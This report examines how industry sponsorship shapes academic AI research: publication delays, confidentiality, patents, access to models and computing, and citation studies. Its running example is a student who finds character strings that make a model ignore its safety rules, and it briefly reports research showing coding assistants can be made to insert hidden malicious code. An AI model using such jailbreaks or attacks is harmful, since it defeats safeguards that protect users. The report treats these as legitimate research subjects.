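Suppose a doctoral student discovers that certain strings of odd characters make the sponsor's language model ignore its safety rules. The student also invents an automatic way to find them and describes both in a paper for a conference with a deadline of 29 January 2027. The contract uses Michigan's figures, with a 30-day review before submission.

| Date | Event |
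|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The university sends the manuscript to the sponsor |
| 29 January | The conference deadline passes |
| 3 February | The 30-day review ends |
| 4 May | The 90-day patent delay ends |
| 14 May | The next suitable conference closes to submissions |

The student misses the January deadline by five days even if the sponsor has no objection. To be sure of meeting it, the student would have had to finish the paper by 30 December, or by 1 October to allow for a patent delay as well, and few AI researchers finish papers that early.

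The full 120-day delay made this student miss one round of submissions and submit three and a half months later. If the university had sent the manuscript on 25 January, the delay would have lasted until 25 May and the student would have missed both conferences. AI research moves quickly, so another group might well publish the same flaw in the meantime.

Much of this delay is avoidable. Harvard's policy allows the 30 days to run before publication instead of before submission, so the sponsor could read the paper during peer review. A university can also apply for a patent quickly, which ends the delay under the National Academies' clause. The patent delay applies only if the paper contains an invention. A paper that only reported the flaw would probably contain nothing to patent, but one that described the student's method for finding such flaws might, so the more useful paper could be delayed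 longer.

Confidential evidence is a harder problem. If the student used the sponsor's private records of customer conversations to prove how often the flaw occurs, Michigan would remove the records before publication. The student could still publish the conclusion, but referees might reasonably reject a paper without its proof, so the power to delete could block this paper almost as effectively as a veto. Harvard doesn't let sponsors make changes unilaterally, but it too requires the PI to delete confidential information under an earlier agreement.

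The student has some ways around it. UIDP would let the university modify confidential material instead of deleting it, so the paper might give totals without quoting any conversation. The National Academies' definition of confidential information excludes anything the university develops independently, so the sponsor has no claim to the new evidence if the student can reproduce the flaw on the public version of the model without using the private records. Answers the student collects by testing the model should also count as results under Michigan's terms, because only data the sponsor provides can be confidential. A separate agreement on access to the model might have different rules.

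Researchers also delay publication for a different reason, which is to give a company time to repair a security flaw. They report the flaw privately and wait, commonly for about 90 days in software security, so that attackers cannot exploit it first. This delay can be as long as a patent delay, but it protects the model's users rather than somebody's commercial rights, and the researcher normally sets the date. If the student reported the flaw on 4 January, the sponsor's 90 days to repair it would end on 4 April. The patent delay would still have a month to run, even if the sponsor had fixed the model in January.

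The university is probably safer if the student chooses to wait for repairs before publishing than if a contract requires it. BIS accepts reviews for patents and for proprietary information, but a clause that made researchers wait for repairs would fit neither category.

The sponsor might also end the project. Sponsored research agreements commonly let either side do so with notice, although Michigan's term sheet does not mention termination. Under a 30-day notice clause, a sponsor that gave notice on 3 February could stop paying on 5 March, two months before the student was free to publish. The right to publish would normally survive, but the student might have no money for the extra experiments that referees often want. The sponsor's rights can also survive. UIDP advises both sides to consider this when writing review clauses, since most papers appear after a project ends, and Michigan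 protects marked confidential information for five years.

### Patents, code and joint ownership

The student may be free to publish the method but have no say over who uses it. At Michigan, the university and the sponsor each own what their employees invent, and they share ownership of joint inventions. The sponsor also gets a free licence to use the project's inventions in its internal research, so it could test its own models with the student's method.

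The sponsor needs a further agreement to get a commercial licence, and typically has 45 days to request the licence and up to three months to negotiate it. If the sponsor obtained an exclusive licence to a patent on the method, other companies could read the paper but could not use the method commercially without permission. An AI company could then control a tool for finding faults in its competitors' products.

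MIT's usual terms are similar. MIT generally owns the intellectual property from a sponsored agreement. Under MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*, sponsors can get exclusive, non-exclusive or internal-use licences to inventions that MIT's researchers make alone. IBM seems to have obtained more in 2017. According to the technology news site CIOL, MIT and IBM would jointly own the intellectual property that the lab produced, and IBM would have an option to use it in commercial products.

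These two terms fit together oddly. The National Academies say either joint owner may use or license an invention without asking the other, unless they have agreed otherwise, so IBM would need no option. CIOL may have simplified the terms, or the contract may limit what each owner can do. The difference matters to anyone outside the lab, because under the ordinary rule MIT could license a testing method to IBM's competitors. MIT gave no ownership terms when it announced the successor lab in 2026, so the old ones may no longer apply.

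Berkeley's Open Research Commons made a stronger promise about publication than the MIT–IBM lab did. Facebook AI expected researchers at the Commons to publish all the work and open-source the code. The MIT–IBM lab's scientists were also to publish, but Design World reported only that they would "contribute to the release of open source material", which leaves room to keep some code private. The lab's many articles are good evidence that joint ownership is compatible with publishing, but we can't tell from them whether other papers came out late or not at all.

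Releasing code openly does not determine who owns the inventions behind it. Fierce Sensors reported that Berkeley and all its commercial partners would share the intellectual property from the Commons, so a company that joined might have rights that an outsider lacked. In 2005, American technology companies and universities had proposed a more generous rule. Under their Open Innovation Principles, anyone could use software inventions from their collaborations without a licence.

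For research on trustworthy AI, Berkeley's expectation probably matters more than a favourable patent clause, because another group that wants to check a robustness result needs the paper and the code far more than ownership. But an expectation is weaker than a contractual duty, and the companies might not agree that it covers code that reveals something about their products.

### How often sponsors delay or block papers

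No published survey seems to have asked researchers in AI joint labs how often a sponsor held back their work. The broadest evidence on industry funding in general is from Germany. *Delay and secrecy*, by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, analysed a 2008 survey of 1,060 researchers there in all fields. Of the 341 with some industry funding, 41% said outside funding had led to a partial or complete ban on publishing, and another 9% reported a delay. Among the 515 whose outside money came entirely from other sources, 7% reported a ban and 7% a delay.

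The 41% is the share of industry-funded researchers who reported a ban, not the share of papers that companies blocked. A researcher with one restricted project and ten open ones would have answered yes. The sample also included applied research institutes, such as those of the Fraunhofer Society. The averages that Czarnitzki and colleagues published imply that about 31% of industry-funded university researchers reported a ban, still far above the roughly 7% of university researchers with other outside funding.

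Researchers who accept company money may already care less about publishing. After adjusting for differences between researchers with and without outside funding, Czarnitzki and colleagues estimated that raising industry's share of a researcher's outside budget by ten percentage points increased the chance of a publication delay or ban from 25.3% to 29.7% for an average researcher. They did not claim to have proved cause and effect.

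Most of the American evidence concerns the life sciences. In a survey of over 2,000 academics that Kneller and colleagues summarise, 20% had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of these, 28% (about 6% of all respondents) did so to slow the spread of "undesired results". In a 2006 follow-up survey, 5% of life scientists with industry funding reported such a delay for this reason, compared with 1% of those without it.

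The evidence is mixed on whether AI researchers have less trouble than life scientists. Drug companies depend heavily on patents, while AI researchers often post papers and code within weeks of finishing them. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a survey of roughly 1,050 trainees, found data withholding more serious in the life sciences than in computer science or chemical engineering. But in the German figures, about 60% of the industry-funded engineers reported a ban, against about 20% of the industry-funded life scientists. Those figures had no separate category for computer science, and AI research for a company could resemble either group.

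The surveys are also old, and none covers the large commercial models that companies now sell. It is reasonable to expect more restrictions on AI research with company money than without it, but not to assume that the surveys' percentages apply to AI research.

Czarnitzki and colleagues cite a 1998 study of American university–industry research centres, which more closely resemble joint labs. In that study, 53% of the centres let companies delay publication and 35% let them delete information. These figures measure what the centres permitted, and companies may seldom have used those powers.

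A more encouraging finding comes from Kneller and colleagues, who interviewed 90 companies in 2008 and found that tensions over publication were frequent in narrowly focused projects but rare in exploratory ones. In the exploratory projects, a company often named a broad area and then chose among proposals from university scientists, much as the MIT–IBM lab does. The Illinois institute's detailed lists of problems look more like focused research, so publication may cause more friction there. However, most of the companies described projects they considered successful, so the worst disputes may be missing from the interviews.

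### What no clause covers

All the publication clauses apply only once there is a manuscript, and a researcher who hopes for another year's funding may decide not to write one. In the survey of over 2,000 life scientists, the category for delays meant to slow the release of undesired results included self-censorship by researchers as well as delays imposed by sponsors.

Contracts with sponsors explain only part of the secrecy among researchers. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* describes a survey in which about 30% of scientists had withheld results from colleagues before publication in the previous three years. Of these, 67% called protecting their own ability to publish a very important reason, while 21% said the same of honouring agreements with industry sponsors. Company influence may also extend beyond research funding. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*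 reported on a survey of more than 1,800 life scientists, in which those who withheld data were more likely to have other relationships with industry.

Junior researchers are probably the most exposed. In the German study, group leaders and people with many publications were less likely to report delays or bans, after adjusting for who obtained funding. Czarnitzki and colleagues suggest that these researchers have more bargaining power. Doctoral students have little of it, and may also hope to work for the sponsor or keep using its models.

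Informal requests are also hard to regulate. UIDP tells university and company researchers not to make side agreements about the timing or content of papers, but a casual suggestion isn't really an agreement. One scientist quoted in *How Do Scientists Define Openness* said companies typically had 30 to 60 days to check a paper, "but there are delaying tactics".

The contract's delays on the student's paper would end on 4 May 2027. If the lab opened its next call for proposals that month, as MIT's did in 2026, the student's supervisor would be asking the sponsor for another year of funding just as the paper came out. Nothing in the contract would stop the supervisor from suggesting that the student delay the paper until the lab announced its decisions in August.

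## Computing power, models and data supplied by the sponsor

A company can support a university in kind, with computing credits, model access, data or staff time instead of money. In research on trustworthy AI, this can matter more than money. If a sponsor withdraws its support, the university can rent other computers, but it usually cannot get access to the internals of a commercial model elsewhere.

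### What each experiment needs

The MIT professor who wanted to test models on misspelled questions needs only black-box access, which means being able to send questions to a model and record its answers. Anyone with an account can do this with a public model. Testing five models on ten misspelled versions of each of 2,000 questions would mean collecting 100,000 answers and paying the companies' usual fees.

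Rare failures are hard to find with black-box access. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, a researcher who asks 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Some companies also supply log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With these, the researcher could calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear.

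*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes log-probabilities as grey-box access, which is limited access to a model's internals. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. The paper covers tests for dangerous capabilities, but the same access levels suit research on robustness.

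White-box access would help the doctoral student who found strings of odd characters that defeat a model's safety rules. The student could see which small changes to a string push the model towards the forbidden answer, and so search for bad strings much faster. To explain why the strings work, the student would also need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise says that some research on alignment and on how models work internally needs access to weights. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would be enough for much of this work, though it might not share the flaws of the sponsor's model.

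| Question | What the researcher needs | Possible without the company's help? |
|---|---|---|
| How often do misspellings cause wrong answers? | The model's answers | Yes, for any public model |
| How likely is one specific rare answer? | Log-probabilities | Yes, for open-weight models; otherwise only if the company supplies them |
| Which part of the model causes a failure? | Weights and internal calculations | Only for open-weight models |
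| Would different training prevent the failure? | A model to retrain and enough computing | Only for open-weight models or small models built from scratch |
| How often do real users meet the failure? | Usage records | Rarely |

Usage records are the hardest to replace. Researchers can ask volunteers to share their conversations, but volunteers may not be typical users. The company has the full records and can decide which ones researchers see, as Meta could in its studies of the 2020 American election.

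### The price of one experiment

The need for computing power is clearest when researchers train a model from scratch. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) measured how long this would take on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that universities own. Training Pythia-1B, a small language model, would take 18 days on four Nvidia A100s, a common data-centre GPU.

In 2024, reserving a machine with eight A100s from AWS for five years cost about $650,000, or about $1.86 per GPU-hour. One training run uses 1,728 GPU-hours (4 × 18 × 24), so it costs about $3,200.

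A robustness experiment needs several training runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding misspelled text to the training data makes a model more reliable. Training three models on ordinary text and three on the altered text would give some idea of whether any difference was due to chance. The six runs would cost about $19,000, or an eighth of the smallest award the MIT–IBM lab expects to make. On a single set of four GPUs, they would take 108 days.

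This is probably an underestimate for 2024, because a researcher who rents GPUs for a few months cannot expect a five-year rate. Buying the machine would have cost less than $200,000, but the university would also have had to house and maintain it. Prices may have changed a lot since then.

Larger models soon become unaffordable. A version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, about seven times as many, would take 77 days to train on eight A100s. At the same rate, six runs would cost about $165,000, more than the smallest MIT–IBM award, and the model would still be far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Many researchers therefore fine-tune an existing model, training it a little further on new data. This is much cheaper, but it can't show how the model would have turned out if the developer had trained it differently from the start.

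### What academics have

Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Researchers could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, so even one 18-day run would have been difficult. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. One said the wait for GPUs could last two or three days, and others reported longer waits before conference deadlines.

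The survey was small and recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so researchers dissatisfied with their computing resources may have been more likely to answer. Few comparable surveys exist, however, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) repeated its figures in November 2026, when they were more than two years old.

In a larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors from 118 institutions about the computing used for 312 papers. They also analysed 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46.

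Only about 17% of papers listed the number of GPUs used, and the listed numbers were often too low. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the author's own account for 140 papers. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper listed in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper.

The figure of four GPUs in both studies doesn't show that four are enough. Researchers with four GPUs choose experiments that fit on them, and nobody can count the papers they would have attempted with more.

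It is also unclear how much additional computing power would help. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to receive more citations, though these institutions may also have better-known researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing and reached the conclusion in its title. Only 38.5% of those papers reported both the type and number of GPUs, so its main comparisons rest on a minority of them. A shortage of GPUs probably limits the questions academics can ask more than it stops them from writing good papers.

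### How sponsors fill the gap

A sponsor can pay for a computing cluster that many researchers share, give them credits for its cloud service or models, or let them use a model free or before its release. Its own staff can also run the experiments inside the company and send back the results. This suits models and records that the company considers too sensitive to share, but the university researchers have to trust work they can't fully check. Having company staff run the experiments is easiest to arrange in a joint lab such as MIT's, where every project already has a company scientist.

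Berkeley's Open Research Commons gives its researchers access to company computing power. They can attempt larger experiments than the university's machines would allow, but a student who wants to continue after the company leaves will have to find other computers or scale down the experiment.

Researchers at the Thomson Reuters lab at Imperial use the university's own cluster rather than computing power supplied by the sponsor. Imperial College London's *Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab* page also places the lab inside the Department of Computing. The company's distinctive contribution is its professional content. If Thomson Reuters left, the researchers might lose this data but would keep their computers. However, Imperial has to supply computing capacity that other researchers at the university may also want.

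NextGenAI is a consortium of OpenAI and 15 research institutions, with no shared research unit, so it isn't a joint lab. OpenAI committed $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models (*Introducing NextGenAI*, 2025). Divided equally, that would be about $3.3 million per institution, but the total mixes cash with OpenAI's own services, so its value to a particular university is hard to judge.

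According to Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*, Oxford's five-year collaboration under NextGenAI included grants for researchers working on joint projects with OpenAI, a pilot to digitise 3,500 old dissertations, and access for 3,000 academics and staff to ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. An Oxford researcher who wanted to audit OpenAI's models without OpenAI's participation might not qualify for a grant. University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* also promised funding, computing power and joint projects on AI applications that broadly benefit society. NextGenAI therefore seems to focus mainly on using AI, and only incidentally on whether people can trust it.

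### Credits and cash in the UK biosecurity lab

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Although the lab is to be an independent non-profit rather than a joint lab, its funding clearly shows how in-kind support differs from cash.

The UK government is to provide £100 million for an AI biosecurity lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic up to £200 million between them. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that none of the companies' share was cash. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its models through its biodefence programme. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Only a third of the possible £300 million can therefore be spent on salaries or laboratory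 equipment.

The companies' £200 million may also cost them much less than that. If a company spends 40p on computing for every £1 of credits a customer uses, £100 million in credits would cost it £40 million, or less if the lab left some unused. The benefit to the lab depends on what it would otherwise have bought. If it had planned to spend £20 million on that company's models, the credits free £20 million for other purposes. The remaining £80 million in credits buys extra use of the models, which may be valuable, but the lab would probably have chosen to spend £80 million differently.

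Credits also tie the lab to the company that supplies them. The lab can't spend OpenAI's credits on Anthropic's models or on equipment such as a freezer. The MIT professor would have the same difficulty, because comparing five companies' models would require credits from all five or some cash.

In-kind support can also be worth more than its stated value. A university can't use a government grant to buy access to a model that a company doesn't sell to the public. Technical support from the people who built the model may be equally hard to buy.

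It is too early to say what the lab will gain from any of this. The announcement gave no start date or period over which the government would spend its £100 million. In the same month, Nvidia promised $250 million in computing for UK AI safety research, which is more directly relevant to trustworthy AI. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it may care less than OpenAI or Anthropic about which company's model turns out to be unsafe.

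Governments give in-kind support too. The UK government has offered its Fundamental AI Research Lab up to £40 million over six years, plus computing time worth tens of millions on the public AI Research Resource. Researchers can't pay salaries with this computing time either, but the government does not sell the models they might want to criticise.

### What the access terms allow

A research contract may protect the right to publish, while a separate agreement governs the use of the sponsor's model. The second agreement matters just as much to a student looking for flaws in the model, because companies commonly forbid ordinary users to bypass a model's safety rules, and the student has to do this. Without written permission, the student could lose access to the model halfway through the experiment.

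Public descriptions of access programmes often omit important details. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes for academic researchers as they stood on 19 September 2026, six of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. Six of the ten did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of how much researchers used it or what they achieved. Between five and seven did not state who was liable for its use. The liability count is a range because two rounds of AI-assisted coding disagreed on it, though they agreed fully about duration.

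Lavinda did not record whether the programmes allowed researchers to test for flaws or publish criticism of the provider. These terms are probably the most important ones for research on trustworthy AI. OpenAI's credits for the American public programme are encouraging because the company set aside up to $1 million specifically for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society.

Outsiders also need access to the model to check a result. Suppose the student publishes the flaw in May 2027 and the sponsor replaces the model in June. A researcher who tries the same strings in July and gets safe answers can't tell whether the company has fixed the flaw or the student made a mistake. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend stable access, which lets researchers keep using the same version after an update. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but they can't repeat the original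 training without the developer's data and code.

The student may also need the old version to run extra experiments that referees request after a one-year award has ended. A careful university would ask for access to that exact version until some months after publication. The sponsor might reasonably object to the cost of running an outdated model, but it could instead agree to rerun specified tests on request.

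Universities also cause delays. Lavinda obtained a free workspace for 25 people from an AI company, but university policy required a review even of free tools. Eighteen days after the request, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case, reported by the person who was waiting. Still, it suggests an advantage of joint labs, whose lawyers can settle such questions once, for all projects.

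### Models that are not public

Researchers who rely on public access can't study the strongest models until their developers release them, if they ever do. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

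Even organisations with early access may get little time to test a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the British institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Doctoral students would struggle to design one good experiment in that time.

A joint lab helps researchers study a particular model only if the sponsor makes that model. IBM can give MIT researchers full access to its Granite models, but not to Mythos, which another company makes.

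Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders deeper access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an outsider with deeper access could leak or misuse the model. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, but admit some of the technical tools are not yet efficient enough to use reliably at scale.

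### The public alternative in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) lets American researchers apply for computing, data and models that federal agencies and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI was among its first subjects. The pilot was set to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reported that NAIRR was becoming a permanent part of the foundation's research infrastructure.

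On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a $35 million award from NSF to run a NAIRR operations centre for five years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that the NAIRR pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators. The award, about $7 million a year, pays for coordination, a national website and help for users. It does not pay for research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR has also not yet been formally established in law, though MeriTalk reported that senators had reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026.

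CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's initial capacity was equal to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, while Meta alone planned to have more than 350,000 by the end of that year. About 87.5% of the pilot's capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. The remaining machines provided the equivalent of about 625 H100s and were shared with other researchers.

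NAIRR has gained resources since then, so CSET's estimate of its size is out of date. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million hours on H100 GPUs, enough to run about 114 of them for a year. Training Khandelwal and colleagues' small model takes 768 hours on these GPUs (four for eight days), so Voltage Park's contribution alone could cover about 1,300 training runs of that size. The contribution would be of little use to anyone hoping to match a leading company's model.

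Demand for the National AI Research Resource exceeded supply from the start. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* quoted NSF's director as saying that 50 projects had passed review but there were not enough resources for all of them. Access may also favour universities that are already well equipped. Allen and Taufer report that research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on NSF's national computing resources between 2014 and 2023.

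NAIRR relies on companies more than its name suggests. NSF lists Nvidia's support at $30 million, including $24 million in cloud computing, and Microsoft's at $20 million in credits. AWS offered credits for at least 20 projects, and IBM supplied datasets and benchmarks for testing safety and trust. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to Claude, but only for work related to climate change. Companies may become even more important, because the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* urges NSF to form more partnerships with vendors as demand and hardware costs outpace public investment.

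But with NAIRR, researchers depend on many companies rather than one, and they can apply without finding a partner at any of them. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that used NAIRR's computers to test AI coding assistants and found that an attacker could make them insert hidden malicious code. It also describes the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which is meant to let researchers examine the internal calculations of large language models. A joint lab might support this kind of research, but neither team needed a sponsor to approve its research question.

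### Depending on the sponsor

Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* that independent evaluators need access to the advanced systems on which companies' models run, but companies have little incentive to help possible competitors. They propose more federal funding. A joint lab can also provide access, since a company may trust researchers it already works with more than strangers. Studying a model on the sponsor's terms will often be better for the public than not studying it at all.

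The sponsor can take the access away. Facebook did this in 2021, when it disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory. A company can also do it less directly, by letting a student's credits run out or by retiring a model for ordinary commercial reasons in the middle of a doctorate. Researchers know this, and a group that needs the sponsor's model for its next three papers has a reason to avoid annoying the sponsor. None of the surveys of academic computing included a question about how often this concern changes what researchers study or publish.

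Shutting out a critic would also damage the company's credibility, because independent testing, as Charnock and colleagues point out, makes its safety claims more believable. This risk protects a well-known professor better than a student with a little-known project.

Public money can greatly ease the shortage of computing power. For many robustness studies, a few more GPUs and an open-weight model would be enough, and Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were already the ones researchers used most. But money alone cannot give researchers access to closed models or a company's usage records, so governments would have to negotiate for that access or require it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what this means in practice.

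## What industry-funded academic research produces

Nobody seems to have measured what joint labs as a group publish on trustworthy AI. There is far more evidence about industry funding in general, most of it from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their authors, funders and citations. The results vary widely depending on how researchers decide which papers are linked to industry.

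### Two ways to count

One way to identify industry's papers is to look at where the authors work. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) matched the institutions named on AI papers to a public register that labels each organisation as a company, a university or something else, and counted any paper with a company author as industry's. The other way is to read the acknowledgements, where authors thank the organisations that funded the work.

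Checking a paper's author list and checking its acknowledgements can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it has ties to industry. Suppose an MIT professor wins an MIT–IBM award to test models on misspelled questions and writes the paper with an IBM scientist. The author list shows the link to IBM even if the acknowledgements omit it. If the IBM scientist contributes too little to be an author, only the acknowledgements can show the link.

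| Link to a company | Count by affiliation | Count by funder |
|---|---|---|
| A company scientist is an author | Finds it | Misses it unless the authors thank the company |
| A company pays a student but has no author on the paper | Misses it | Finds it if the authors thank the company |
| A company supplies free computing | Misses it | Finds it only if the authors mention it and the database records it |
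| An author worked for the company until last year | Misses it | Misses it |

Counting papers by author affiliation usually gives a much higher figure for industry involvement than counting them by acknowledged funding. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Nearly 28% had an author at a company, and the share peaked at 36% in 2022. Company employees alone wrote only 2.7% of all the papers, so about nine in ten of the industry papers were joint work of some kind. At ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, about a third of papers had a company author, but only about 11% of all papers there between 2018 and 2022 thanked a company for funding.

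The lower figure is closer to what company money pays for at universities, but it depends on authors disclosing that money, and public records can miss much of it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that such records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the journal editors it studied.

### Citations to industry-funded papers

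The 11% figure comes from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), an analysis of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas took the funders' names from Scopus, a publication database that extracts them mainly from acknowledgements. Scopus lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, so they replaced it with another conference.

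There were 78,333 funders to classify. One person looked up the roughly 4,200 names that appeared ten or more times and classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Merging different names for the same firm left 216 companies. Software then searched the rarer names for close matches to those 216. This search could find another branch of Google, but not a small company that had funded only a few papers. The term "Big Tech" in the paper's title is also loose, because any company that appeared often enough counted.

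The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The data end there, so it is unclear whether the fall continued once companies began selling chatbots to the public. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were starting to release research through their own websites instead of conferences. That would better explain a fall in papers by company staff than in papers by academics with company funding.

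Industry-funded papers received more citations than the others. Gnewuch and Ruas reported that 12% of them had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none, though these percentages come from an unusual calculation.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
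| Government or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. Each funding group's h5-index was its threshold for counting a paper as highly cited: 570 citations for industry-funded papers, 893 for papers with government or non-profit funding, and 380 for unfunded papers. This favours small groups, because a large group has a higher h5-index and so a higher threshold.

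A fairer comparison would use the same citation threshold for every group. If we assume, as a rough guide, that halving the threshold doubles the number of papers that qualify, about 1,400 papers with government or non-profit funding would have at least 570 citations (893 × 893 / 570). That is 5.6% of the group, compared with about 1.3% of unfunded papers. On this estimate, industry-funded papers were about twice as likely to be highly cited as those with government or non-profit funding, rather than three times. The medians of 86 and 44 have about the same ratio.

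A twofold difference is still large, but industry funding may explain little of it. Companies can choose researchers whose work already attracts attention, or topics that are about to become popular. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that selective funding can influence a field without any misconduct, and Holman and Bruner's simulated drug company succeeded in the same way. Useful tools also attract citations. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a software library from Meta that researchers cite whenever they build a model with it.

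The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas wrote that funding type therefore accounted for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but squaring the correlation, the usual method, gives 1.8%. Almost all the variation is among papers with the same type of funding.

Earlier studies are inconclusive. Färber and Tampakis found that papers with company authors were cited significantly more often, and one study they summarise still found a difference after adjusting for year, topic and number of institutions. Another, of 15,000 papers from 2004 to 2016, found no significant citation advantage. These adjustments would not remove the effect of a company picking the most promising professor in a department.

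Gnewuch and Ruas also concluded that industry-funded research was insular. The share of its citations that went to other industry-funded papers was two percentage points higher than the average share across all three funding groups. But the other two groups, unfunded papers and papers with government or non-profit funding, favoured their own by more, so industry-funded papers were the least insular on this measure. Two points could still be a proportionally large increase for a small group. For example, a rise from 12% to 14% is proportionally larger than one from 50% to 53%.

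Industry-funded papers cited slightly more recent work. The papers they cited were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding, a difference of about seven weeks. For unfunded papers, the average was slightly over five years. A difference that small seems unlikely to do much harm to science.

The study's categories are a bigger problem than its statistics for comparing joint labs with other funding. Gnewuch and Ruas put governments and philanthropists in the same group, had no category for safety, and did not separate joint labs from other industry funders. It is also unclear how their rule for classifying funders would apply to a body such as the MIT–IBM lab, which is partly a company and partly a university.

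### Safety papers by company staff

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at safety but grouped papers by the authors' employers. They selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including MIT.

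Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help identify the safety papers and sort them into eight categories. They then divided the credit by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

The companies concentrated on testing and evaluation and on alignment, which here mostly means further training to make a model behave as intended. Most of the testing took place before a model's release, and the researchers roughly estimate that only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems in use. Work on ethics and bias made up a far larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'.

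Companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than universities did (16% versus 12%, after adjustment for authorship). However, they are criticized for studying models in the laboratory and publishing little about what happened to customers, even though they had the usage records.

To test this, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained them. The universities did not do much better, but unlike the companies, they lacked the records.

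The gap also varied by subject. Misinformation was a topic in about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers. Accuracy, which covered invented facts and coding errors, was more common in company papers (1.6%) than in university papers (0.8%). Companies have an obvious reason to study accuracy, since a business customer who receives a wrong answer may stop paying.

However, a keyword search can misclassify papers. It counts a paper that mentions hospitals once in its abstract as medical, but misses a careful study of patients that uses other words. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. These often describe safety tests, so companies may have disclosed more about risks in use than their papers suggest.

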